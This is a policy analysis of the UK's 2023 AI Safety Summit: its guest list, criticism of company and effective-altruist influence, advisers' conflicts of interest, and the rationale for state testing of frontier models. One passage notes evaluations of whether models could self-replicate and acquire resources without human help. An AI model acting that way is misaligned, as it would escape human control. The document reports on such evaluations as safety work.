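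AI Now and Mozilla were on both the list of signatories and the guest list, so some of the objectors had been invited. AI Now's Amba Kak spoke at the summit about concentrated power. On the first day, civil society participants issued a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which urged leaders to prioritise regulating well-established harms. Its examples included software that affects workers' pay and autonomy, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration and schools. Other organisations therefore raised many of the unions' concerns at Bletchley Park.

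These groups had less access on the second day of the summit. Clifford told MPs that this day had a separate invitation list. Sunak met like-minded governments and the nine AI developers that agreed to testing before release, while Donelan chaired a parallel meeting of ministers from all 28 countries. Clifford did not mention any civil society groups attending either meeting.

### What the government said in reply

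Clifford had explained the size of the summit in posts on X in early October. He expected the 100 or so places to be divided roughly between cabinet ministers, the heads of frontier AI companies, academics and international civil society. He said the small venue and the government's wish for a focused discussion meant "very tough decisions about invitations", as quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. He denied letting large companies "pull up the drawbridge" behind them, and said that firms building potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny than others. Viscount Camrose called the lack of space a "downside of Bletchley Park" but thought it had imposed discipline on attendance and the agenda.

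A limit on numbers does not explain how officials divided the places, although a small meeting may well have been easier to steer towards agreement and could never have included everyone with an interest in AI. The limit also proved flexible, as about 150 representatives attended, according to the University of Oxford. Under Clifford's rough division, academics and civil society would together have had half the places, but they made up 38 per cent of the organisations on the list. Companies and industry bodies made up a third.

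Clifford had also said that only companies building the most powerful models would attend, but the final list included Sony, Salesforce, the data company Palantir, the defence company Helsing and several start-ups. There were good reasons to invite some companies that did not build such models, such as the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, which could contribute to a session on misuse. But officials also invited techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry. Having invited a body that represents employers, they could hardly argue that one representing workers was the wrong kind of organisation for a technical summit.

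A union might also have contributed to the discussion of frontier AI itself, since the signatories included United Tech and Allied Workers, which organises technology workers. The best defence of leaving unions out is that their main concern, mass automation, was not on the agenda because the government had assigned it to other forums. That defence depends on the frontier focus being right, and the session on AI in society weakens it.

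The government's second reply was that the summit was only one part of a wider consultation. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (September 2023) promised four events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society, as well as online question-and-answer sessions with Clifford and Donelan. Donelan also held a roundtable with civil society groups. By 31 October the government counted 24 events, most of which ministers had attended. It had added the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs, as partners, and had met chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks.

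Officials did hear views like those in the letter. Their summary recorded warnings about discrimination and disinformation, and worry among the public and in the creative industries about jobs. Participants called for the government to hear from the public and involve civil society, and someone raised the risk of regulatory capture. Officials also reported that participants broadly agreed with the choice of frontier risks, but cautioned that a view in the summary might have come from a single person.

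The consultation therefore answers the charge that ministers listened only to AI companies, but it is much weaker evidence that the people they consulted could influence the summit. Officials had said that the four partner events would feed directly into their planning, but they published the programme on 16 October, before two of the events, techUK's on 17 October and the Royal Society's on 25 October. According to the British Academy, one of the earlier two, on AI for the public good, was a private roundtable. In their summary, officials named no union as a partner or participant. Union representatives may have attended some of the 24 events, but there is no sign that the government sought them out as it did investors and company founders.

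The third reply came a week after the summit, when the Labour MP Dawn Butler told Emran Mian that some organisations had felt left out. Mian said press reports had been "slightly overdone". He said the division between civil society groups concerned with present risks and companies or technical organisations concerned with existential ones was "massively oversold". He pointed out that the groups on the published list were not all interested in the same category of risk, and that companies worked on bias too. Clifford added that one of the taskforce's presentations at the summit had covered bias and social harms. It showed a model giving less ambitious advice when cues in a question suggested that the person asking was working class.

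Mian was right about the list, since the seven rights groups and six existential-risk groups in the table show that officials did not choose civil society guests from one camp. The civil society participants' joint statement also partly supports him, because in it they asked for regulation to guide AI's "current and future trajectory". But they wanted well-established harms to come first, so he was wrong if he meant that the groups had no real disagreement over priorities. He also did not answer Butler's question about the absent organisations, and instead described the variety of those that were there. Neither he nor Clifford explained why the summit included no union, even though it featured a demonstration of a model's bias against working-class people.

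### What critics organised instead

People without an invitation to the Bletchley Park summit could attend the AI Fringe, five days of talks and panels in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, with the British Library as the main venue. According to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023), the organisers ran it independently of the government and wanted to include communities historically left out of discussions of AI. It was not a protest event, and its later collection of perspectives was edited with help from Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the consultancy Milltown Partners and Faculty, an AI company that had a place at the summit.

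The AI and Society Forum, on 31 October, was closer to the letter's aims, and all three coordinators were due to speak there. Coldicutt's team organised it for campaigners, activists and "experts by experience", meaning people who know about a problem from living through it. They offered 154 free tickets and left most of the programme to the participants. Coldicutt's suggested topics included workers' rights, policing and borders, and the environmental cost of computing. The organisers also set aside tickets for academics, funders and businesses, according to the event page, *AI and Society Forum*.

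At one of the Forum's workshops, Connected by Data invited participants to write their own agenda for Bletchley Park. Freeguard (2023) explained in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* that the hosts started from the premise that a summit is one stage in a longer process, and that much of the important work of getting people to agree happens beforehand. On that view, a union invited in the final week would have had little influence. It would have needed to take part in the negotiations over the summer, when officials were settling the scope.

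The People's Panel on AI was the most direct attempt to show how the public could participate. Connected by Data brought together members of the public from across England for a week. They questioned experts, discussed their own experience of AI, attended AI Fringe events and followed the news from the summit, then presented their recommendations to an audience. The panel gave its members time to learn and change their minds, whereas a survey records what people already think, often about something they have barely considered. However, the panel's conclusions cannot be read as a measure of national opinion.

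The panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). This does not fit neatly with either side's account of the dispute. Like Sunak, the members thought AI needed international cooperation, so giving the public a voice need not have shifted the discussion from global risks to domestic ones. But Sunak had proposed a panel of scientific experts, while the members wanted a governing body that included ordinary people. The People's Panel continued after the summit, when Public Voices in AI, a research project on public attitudes, worked with it as an example of meaningful public inclusion.

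## The objection that AI companies and effective altruists shaped the agenda

Other critics said that the companies building frontier AI and effective altruists had been involved in setting the agenda from the start, and often treated the two as a single group. In October 2023 The Citizens, the non-profit that had pressed officials for the guest list, published a report on the Frontier AI Taskforce that attributed the focus on distant risks to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy".

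AI companies and effective altruists both had reasons to welcome a summit on frontier AI, so the choice of subject cannot show which of them got its way. They differ over what should follow. A company looking for an advantage would want voluntary commitments, or rules that its rivals struggle to meet, and would resist anything that kept its best models off the market. Someone who sincerely fears extinction would accept limits that cost these companies a great deal of money. Some people belong to both groups, but an adviser who believes in effective altruism does not necessarily serve a company, and a company's access to ministers is weak evidence of effective altruist influence.

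### How AI companies could gain from talk of danger

A company that warns governments about its own technology can make itself indispensable to them. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Ministers who believe that have to ask the companies. Baroness Stowell's House of Lords committee described this dependence as one route to regulatory capture in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Lobbying is another, but officials who lack technical knowledge may come to depend on a narrow pool of private-sector experts even without it.

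Hogarth quoted and rejected Schmidt's remark in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report. He argued that a neutral third party had to test frontier models, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Hiring researchers into government was therefore partly a defence against capture, but an incomplete one. Some of the new staff came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The taskforce also had no legal power to demand unreleased models and could test them only because companies had agreed to provide them, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

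Companies might also benefit if talk of future risks drew attention away from what they were already doing. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned that dominant firms could distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". The Citizens thought the companies wanted people to forget about biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation. It inferred this motive from the fact that companies would benefit, which is weak evidence, particularly as many of the researchers who signed the extinction statement did not work for them. But if journalists and ministers follow the most dramatic warning, companies benefit whether or not their executives believe it.

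In the most specific version of the charge, critics said that leading AI companies wanted to "pull up the drawbridge" by supporting expensive safety rules now that they were established and their challengers were not. If a law required £5 million of tests before anyone could release a model, a company that spends billions on AI would barely notice, while a start-up with £10 million would lose half its money.

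Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify, so they cannot monitor how people use the downloaded copies or recall them if something goes wrong. A rule that made developers responsible for controlling later use could therefore end open release, even for developers who could afford the tests.

Several witnesses put this argument to the Lords committee. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, said that governments must not let large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. Neil Lawrence, who had warned ministers about existential narratives in June, said that open-source software had once helped Google compete with Microsoft, and that large technology companies now wanted closed systems to avoid being disrupted themselves. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that weak competition policy had already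 left the world with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers.

Some of these critics also had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies and Stability AI publishes open models, so both stood to gain from light rules. The largest companies had differing interests too. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promotes open development. The head of Google DeepMind called Meta's criticisms "preposterous", according to a Bloomberg headline that the House of Lords committee cited. A rule that protected the Forum's founders might have harmed Meta, which is far larger than any start-up, so "Big Tech" is too broad a term for the companies that would gain from rules that keep competitors out.

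Clifford denied the charge in posts about the summit, which Tech Monitor reported. He argued for both scrutiny of potentially dangerous systems and freedom to innovate for companies with a narrower focus, and claimed that start-ups had "no more vocal champion" than him. That approach answers the complaint in principle, because a rule that applies only to the most capable models would spare almost every small company. Whether it works in practice depends on where regulators set the threshold and whether they move it. As computing becomes cheaper, smaller developers can build models that would have counted as frontier AI a few years earlier, so a fixed threshold would gradually catch them.

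Viscount Camrose was similarly cautious about open models. He told the committee that ministers would be "very much in favour" of them if they could be frozen at their current level, but that he worried about what malicious people could do with the next generation. Accepting open models at their current level is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect incumbents from the competition they faced in 2023, and fits better with a fear of misuse. Restrictions based on that fear could still have helped companies with closed models.

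Britain had no binding rules for frontier models in 2023, so critics who said AI companies wanted regulation to keep out rivals were predicting what the summit would lead to. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a later reversal that complicates this prediction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Congress that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. A company that wanted costly rules to keep out rivals would have had less reason to resist. The reversal is more consistent with a company that supports regulation in general, which earns it goodwill and a place in the discussion, but opposes particular rules that would bind it.

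### The complaint from start-ups

Founders and investors had their own reasons for wanting to be at the Bletchley Park summit. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), Hector Zenil, founder of the healthcare company Oxford Immune Algorithmics, said large companies with a commercial agenda could turn the event into an "expensive and misleading marketing exercise". He suspected that chief executives who had invested in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had influenced the decision to concentrate on them, and he wanted a strategy that also covered other kinds of AI. Victor Botev, chief technology officer of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, said small firms and open-source developers often produce new ideas but nobody hears their views on regulation.

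Their complaint only partly overlaps with the unions'. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, also objected to the focus on long-term risks, but she wanted governments to concentrate on building a thriving AI industry. She told Tech Monitor that this meant larger research budgets, sovereign investment funds and more talented people going into start-ups. These measures would not help a worker dismissed by an algorithm. Ministers might have heard even more about growth and less about harm if they had given start-ups the places that unions wanted.

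*King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, published by King's College London after the summit, includes one contributor's view that many of the commercial participants were large multinationals and that start-ups and smaller firms had no part in the detailed discussions. However, the final guest list included several start-ups. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, publicly supported the summit as a chance to ensure that AI benefits everyone, "not just big tech", although Brooks, from the same company, had warned peers about concentration. Small firms were still a minority among the companies, and some were invited because they specialised in safety or defence.

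Rules on frontier models would probably have affected most British firms indirectly, as customers, through the price and choice of models they could build on. The House of Lords committee cited government figures that put the number of AI companies in the country at about 3,170, 60 per cent of them micro-businesses and only 4 per cent large. The committee thought few of them were likely to be building large language models. The rules would therefore have applied directly to only a handful. The committee accordingly asked ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, without favouring either open or closed models.

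### Amba Kak's argument about concentrated power

Amba Kak made a version of the objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. She is executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies, and she attended both days of the summit. On the second day, when Sunak met a smaller group of governments and AI developers, she told the leaders and executives present that they risked entrenching the dominance of a few private companies (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

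Throughout the summit, Kak had heard people assume that larger models will be more capable and that developers will inevitably build them. Larger models need more data, computing power, skilled staff and money. A few companies control most of these. Nvidia has a near monopoly on the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. She reasoned that a government that accepts this growth as inevitable, and asks only how to make it safe, also accepts that those companies will become more powerful. She thought this was bad for democracy and also created more ordinary dangers. For example, if many banks rely on the same few suppliers, one failure can spread through the financial system.

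Before making this argument, she had responded to the voluntary testing agreement Sunak had just announced. She welcomed independent testing but called the agreement fragile, asking why a company would change a product against its own commercial interests. She wanted evaluators to have secure access and legal protection, and wanted systems barred from wide release if their developers had not dealt with the risks. She added that systems already on the market should not get a "clean chit", or free pass, while governments focused on frontier systems.

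The critics of company influence disagreed widely among themselves. Kak wanted enforceable checks before release, so a government could not have met her demands simply by leaving AI developers alone. Start-ups and venture capitalists feared that rules like these checks would favour large firms. Combining strict tests for the most capable models with competition law could satisfy both, and Kak did praise American and British competition authorities for examining AI.

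She also said that she was one of "woefully few" civil society voices in the room, and that people without a direct conflict of interest should lead such discussions. Ministers and executives therefore heard the case against concentrated power at the summit itself, but one speaker among so many companies and governments was unlikely to change an agreement that Sunak had already announced.

### The charge against effective altruists

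The second charge reached a wide audience on 14 September 2023, when Politico published Laurie Clarke's investigation *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. The House of Lords committee cited it twice, and The Citizens also drew on it. The AI Now Institute later relied on it to argue that existential risk had overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI.

The idea also spread across political lines. At the end of the year, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) put it most bluntly: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." The article borrowed the label TESCREAL from the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who use it for a family of beliefs about humanity's technological future that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. The article argued that these groups would have remained obscure without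 money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded.

The Citizens went further than general claims of this kind by naming people and sums of money. Some of the connections listed in its report show that an adviser sympathised with effective altruism. Others show that money went to an adviser or to an organisation that employed him. A conflict of interest also requires a private stake that could interfere with a public duty. Influence on a decision is the hardest to show, because it requires evidence that ministers or officials acted differently as a result.

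Of the people named in the report, Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce's advisory board, has the most connections to AI companies and effective altruism. He ran a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended. He left in 2021 and co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. He had publicly supported effective altruism. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million. At the time Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later became an adviser to ARC, which had received extensive funding from groups linked to the movement.

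This is good evidence of shared belief and of a close social and financial network. The 2017 arrangement was also a conflict of interest, but it concerned an American grant six years before the summit, and The Citizens found it in the relationships section of Open Philanthropy's own account of the grant. The Citizens could not establish the important point for Britain, which was whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI while he advised a body that was preparing to test its models. The non-profit reported in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a Byline Times article based on the same research, that the department had not responded when asked.

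The Citizens also connected David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, with the movement. It listed five grants. Two from Open Philanthropy came to $1.25 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. The total of $2.34 million is in line with the figure of about $2.3 million in Byline Times. The article's claim that Krueger "personally received" this money is more doubtful, because academic grants generally pay for a research group's staff, students and computing, and the report did not give the purpose of any of the five. Krueger had also helped to obtain a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and had worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours, a careers service linked to the movement.

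Krueger's connections included research funding as well as shared beliefs. He also had a better opportunity than Christiano to influence the taskforce, because Hogarth had brought him in to help scope its research programme before the summit. A researcher whose funders care about extinction might well propose experiments on loss of control. But The Citizens did not identify any experiment that Krueger had added or any subject that he had kept out, so its report shows only that he had an opportunity to influence the programme.

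Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila and had taught Krueger there, has connections with companies. Google gave Mila $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020, and $1.5 million in 2022. Bengio also co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought for $230 million in 2020. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees including him, and he stayed on as a research adviser. ServiceNow sells services to British public bodies, including the National Health Service and the Department for Work and Pensions. This could have created a conflict of interest if the taskforce had been choosing suppliers of office software, but it has no obvious connection with whether the summit should discuss extinction.

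The Citizens also wrote, mistakenly, that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would get "early or priority access to models". The companies had in fact promised to give the taskforce access to their models, as the UK government explained when it appointed Hogarth. The mistake affects The Citizens' case because the government was not doing the companies a favour. The arrangement still carries a risk of dependence, as Kak suggested when she asked how independent evaluators could be.

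### Partners, staff and secondments

The taskforce's choice of partners supports the charge more than any one adviser does. Its initial partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities. The taskforce also planned to work with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and RAND, a large American policy research organisation. New staff came from Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as from companies. Few people in this part of the taskforce would have agreed that extinction was a distraction.

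There were practical reasons for these choices. ARC Evals had already tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and few organisations had experience of such tests. A government that wanted to examine these risks would probably have approached the same people whatever its views on effective altruism. But that defence takes the government's interest in loss of control as given, while critics were asking how ministers came to be interested in it and whether they would hear from anyone who doubted that the risk mattered.

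Other partners had different concerns. Trail of Bits is a commercial cybersecurity firm, and Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work for the taskforce, specialised in the safety of critical systems. The Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public more control over technology, sent its two founders to work temporarily at the taskforce, developing tests of AI's social effects. The advisory board's first seven members included three national security officials and a family doctor, none of whom The Citizens connected with effective altruism. The security officials had their own reasons to care about cyberattacks and biological weapons, the risks behind the taskforce's change of name.

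In *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, a register published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Clifford declared that a relative worked as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the existential-risk groups at the summit. In another secondment, the department had temporarily taken on this relative from the centre. The register, last updated in February 2025, does not give the dates or the nature of the work. It is evidence of a close professional circle, but it does not show that the relative had any part in the decisions of 2023.

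### Hogarth's and Clifford's investments

The two investors, Hogarth and Clifford, had the clearest financial interests, which were in companies. Hogarth held shares in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture, which worked on AI safety, and Lakera, which makes security tools for AI. DSIT judged in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* that all four companies fell directly within the taskforce's work. This was a conflict of interest on any ordinary definition. If the taskforce had praised Anthropic's safety work, for example, the shares held by Hogarth, its chair, might have risen in value.

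The department dealt with this mainly by requiring Hogarth to sell shares. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as his stake in the AI company Faculty, which the department had not considered in scope. He sold them at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in price. He kept his shares in Stability AI under an arrangement that denied him any personal gain from them. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information.

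Hogarth continued to work for his venture capital firm, Plural, but took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. His original holdings would not have given him a clear financial reason to prefer one policy. Strict rules for large models might have helped Anthropic, which had closed systems and emphasised safety, but hurt Stability AI.

These terms were stricter than critics could have known in 2023. When Baroness Stowell asked for details that September, DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, replied that she had carried out a full review and that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures. She would not publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive. After questioning Hogarth in public and Munby in private, the House of Lords committee concluded that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and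 the later changes in policy. It still criticised the lack of public information about the measures and the lack of a deadline for confirming that they were complete. It recommended a public statement within six months for future appointments.

Clifford's position was less clear. According to The Citizens, DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First, which Clifford co-founded, in 2017 and in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Hassabis still ran DeepMind, and the government had quoted his support for the summit in its first announcement. The Citizens overstated its findings when it described Clifford as "deep in Google money", because it had found investments by the founders rather than by Google. But Clifford was helping to prepare a summit at which governments would ask DeepMind for commitments, while DeepMind's chief executive was an investor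 in his company. He took a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First for the summit, which kept him out of its daily work but did not end the relationship.

Clifford's declared investments include two other companies at the summit, Faculty and Helsing, although he has since sold his Faculty shares. Neither company was known for building the most powerful general-purpose models, which he had described as the test for attendance. The register does not give the dates of his investments, and there is no evidence that he picked either company for the guest list. DSIT's *Response* (2024) answers a freedom of information request in which the requester quoted the department's earlier assurance that Clifford had declared all relevant conflicts to the permanent secretary. The public cannot tell from that assurance what the conflicts were or how officials dealt with them.

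DSIT later published much more detailed rules for Clifford, covering his appointment in January 2025 as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He could not make new investments in AI, had to stay out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First until ten weeks after the appointment ended, and had to try to sell his Faculty shares at no more than their value when he signed the agreement. The register contains no comparable list for his work on the summit, but it does show that he had invested in Plural, Hogarth's firm, and in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chairs. These investments support the complaint that ministers had drawn two of their most important advisers from the same small circle of investors, though they do not show that either man acted improperly.

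### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's links with AI companies drew suspicion again in September 2026, when he took a senior job at Anthropic while still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the state research funder. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, later told MPs that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and not to share ARIA's information with the company.

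Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI that his roles at Anthropic and ARIA created a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, saying that he did not want to distract from its work. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that MPs wanted to know how the government had cleared the conflict.

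He is due to remain as chair until 6 November under tighter conditions. The agency cannot agree any partnership with Anthropic in that time, and it must report to the department every fortnight on how it uses the safeguards. McDonald defended the conditions but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

Matt Clifford's appointment at Anthropic strengthened an old complaint among start-ups. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, argued that British companies would now compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to champion them against American dominance. Clifford had described himself in almost the same way in 2023.

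Clifford's job at Anthropic in 2026 is not evidence that he favoured the company in 2023. He could not have known that it would hire him, and his critics have not identified a decision he made for its benefit. The move is better evidence of weaknesses in the system. The taskforce had promised that its appointees would follow the usual rules on jobs after government, but those rules cannot remove the contacts and knowledge that make a former adviser valuable. An adviser who may one day work for a company also has a reason not to antagonise it, even without an offer.

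### Who could have changed the government's mind

The taskforce's appointments of Christiano, Bengio and Krueger look more like a result of the government's new interest in extreme risks than its cause. The taskforce did not announce them until September 2023. Sunak had reposted the extinction statement by the end of May, and the taskforce had turned towards safety by the time Hogarth became its chair in June. Some of the three may have advised officials informally before September, and they could still have affected the details of the taskforce's research.

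Clifford and the company executives were involved earlier. According to TIME, Clifford helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He thought governments needed a channel to OpenAI and Anthropic like those they have with one another. Sunak met three of those executives on 24 May and discussed existential threats with them. This comes much closer to showing influence on a decision than anything in The Citizens' report about effective altruism, though it shows only that they had access at the right moment, not what Sunak would have done without it.

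Public events are a simpler explanation for the government's focus. ChatGPT had shown millions of people how quickly AI was improving, and then Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement. A prime minister with no links to effective altruism might have responded as Sunak did. Effective altruists could reasonably claim some credit, because people in and around the movement had spent years developing the arguments that suddenly became prominent. But persuading a government through research and public statements is ordinary politics, and unions and charities try to do the same.

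Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's report that the department's only frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had "materially influenced" Britain's investments in frontier safety. Rajkumar was a doctoral student whom Donelan had recruited in April. The Citizens did not mention him. The extent of one student's influence suggests that the department had little expertise and that any well-informed adviser could easily have shaped its thinking.

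The House of Lords committee called this problem groupthink, in which one intellectual viewpoint becomes dominant because nobody systematically challenges it. This can happen without any conflict of interest. Advisers who share assumptions about which risks matter may recommend one another's work in good faith, and officials who know little about the subject may mistake that agreement for a consensus among experts. The committee judged the risk of capture "real and growing". It recommended that the department invite outside criticism of its policies, assign people to argue against them, train officials better and measure how new rules affect competition.

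When the committee asked Camrose what his department was doing about the risk, he talked about removing barriers to innovation for smaller companies and did not propose stronger safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that, after the government's formal response to the report, Stowell wrote to Donelan to criticise the lack of action to protect competition and to guard against regulatory capture in key public bodies.

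## How ministers and taskforce leaders defended the focus

Ministers and their advisers gave five reasons for focusing on frontier AI. They said that international bodies had neglected it, that much more powerful models were only months away, and that the state had to be able to test those models itself. They also said that existing regulators were already dealing with present harms, and that the choice between present and future risks was a false one. They made most of this case to MPs and peers at parliamentary hearings between September and November 2023.

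### Neglect and urgency

On the Politico Tech podcast, Donelan said of the global discussion that "there hasn't been in-depth work… solely on the Frontier", as Marsh quotes her. Clifford gave more detail when he and Emran Mian gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. He said that the G7, the OECD and the United Nations were all working on AI, and that the G20 had included a line about AI in a communiqué, but that Bletchley was the first international meeting on AI safety. If other bodies already covered AI in general, another broad meeting would have added little, whereas one about the frontier could start a discussion that governments were not yet having.

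Marsh's reply that well-funded organisations already worked on catastrophic risk does not fully answer this point, because charities and research groups cannot commit 28 countries to a joint scientific report. But a neglected subject deserves attention only if it matters, and Donelan's argument is about how to use an international summit. It does not show that frontier risks should also lead policy at home.

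Clifford argued that the issue was important and urgent because investment in AI models was growing so quickly. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. He told MPs that in 2024 OpenAI and its rivals would release models that had received between 10 and 100 times that investment, which would mean $600 million to $6 billion each. He said he had seen no comparable moment in 12 years of investing in new technology.

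The argument links large budgets to danger through three claims: more investment generally produces more capable models; neither governments nor developers can predict what a particular model will be able to do, especially in a specialised field such as biology; and companies usually make their models available to almost anyone. If all three are true, people might discover a dangerous ability only after millions of users have access to it.

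Clifford thought the risk from the models of 2023 was "relatively low" and called the period "the calm before the storm". Birtwistle's complaint that the summit was about models that did not exist yet was therefore accurate. Clifford answered that governments had to prepare before the models existed if they wanted to test them before release.

Hogarth had made a similar case in September, when he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the computing power available to a single model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. He also said other developers caught up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 was once the only model of its size, but by then there were more than 100. He expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. This spread is another reason to act early, because a government can negotiate more easily with three or four companies than with a hundred.

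At the summit he was more cautious. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, he told delegates that nobody there knew for sure "how or if" the next jumps in computing power would produce new abilities or harms. That uncertainty is a good reason to test models, but it also means that ministers could not show that new harms were coming. Clifford's forecast was at least specific enough to check against models released later.

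### Why the state wanted to test models itself

The University of Oxford quotes Sunak as saying, like Hogarth, that Britain should not rely on AI companies to "mark their own homework". When MPs asked why the country needed an AI Safety Institute, Mian credited the phrase to Sunak and gave three reasons: companies are in a hurry to sell their products, they have an interest in the results of their own tests, and the science of testing AI is so new that public money can do a great deal to advance it.

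Clifford used GPT-4's release to illustrate the commercial pressure on AI companies. OpenAI tested the model for six months before releasing it, which he thought was responsible. But the company could wait because it had no serious rival selling a similar chatbot. By late 2023 it had several, and each month spent testing a new model would delay sales by a month.

He also argued that companies cannot adequately test for some threats to national security, however sincerely they try. A developer can ask its model how to make a pathogen more infectious, but the developer would need to know where real attackers get stuck to judge whether the answer would help one. Much of that knowledge is secret, and intelligence agencies and defence scientists do not share it freely with technology companies.

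In his evidence to the Lords, Hogarth said the taskforce's main aim was "state capacity", the government's ability to understand and act on a technology. He compared AI with fertility treatment. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and Parliament passed a law on fertility treatment in 1990, after an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. He said Britain managed that change well because its universities and public bodies understood the science. In AI, many leading researchers had left universities to found or join companies, so the state lacked that expertise.

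Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, challenged Hogarth's comparison with Warnock. She pointed out that Warnock was a philosopher, yet Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She doubted that AI researchers could design good safeguards on their own. Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for 11 weeks. He also cited the family doctor on his board as someone who understood the public's experience.

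Neil Lawrence, giving evidence beside him, said he was a little annoyed to hear that government lacked expertise, since he had advised it for seven years. He noted that public money was already funding a £30 million research programme on responsible AI, and asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work.

Both critics objected to how Hogarth built the taskforce, but neither thought the state should leave testing to companies. In November, Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee a further reason for public testing. Before a new medicine reaches large trials, scientists test it in glassware, then on animals, then on a handful of people. She said AI had no equivalent of even these early stages, so the institute would have to invent them.

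The weak point was that the tests depended on a voluntary agreement. Clifford admitted that, in theory, companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Viscount Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that ministers had no objection in principle to a law, but that nobody in the world yet had the evidence to write a good one for frontier AI. He expected binding requirements to come eventually. His official Lizzie Greenhalgh argued that a voluntary scheme let the institute start work at once. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but the scheme gave companies some control over the evidence that ministers were waiting for.

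### Dividing the work with existing regulators

Camrose described existing regulators as the backbone of the government's approach, because they understand how people use AI in their own sectors. A central team in his department would look out for new risks and advise the regulators. Greenhalgh said this team considered every kind of AI risk, including those outside frontier AI. Mian told MPs that regulators were already acting. The Information Commissioner had taken at least two significant enforcement actions, the competition authority was studying foundation models, and the medicines regulator was working on AI in healthcare.

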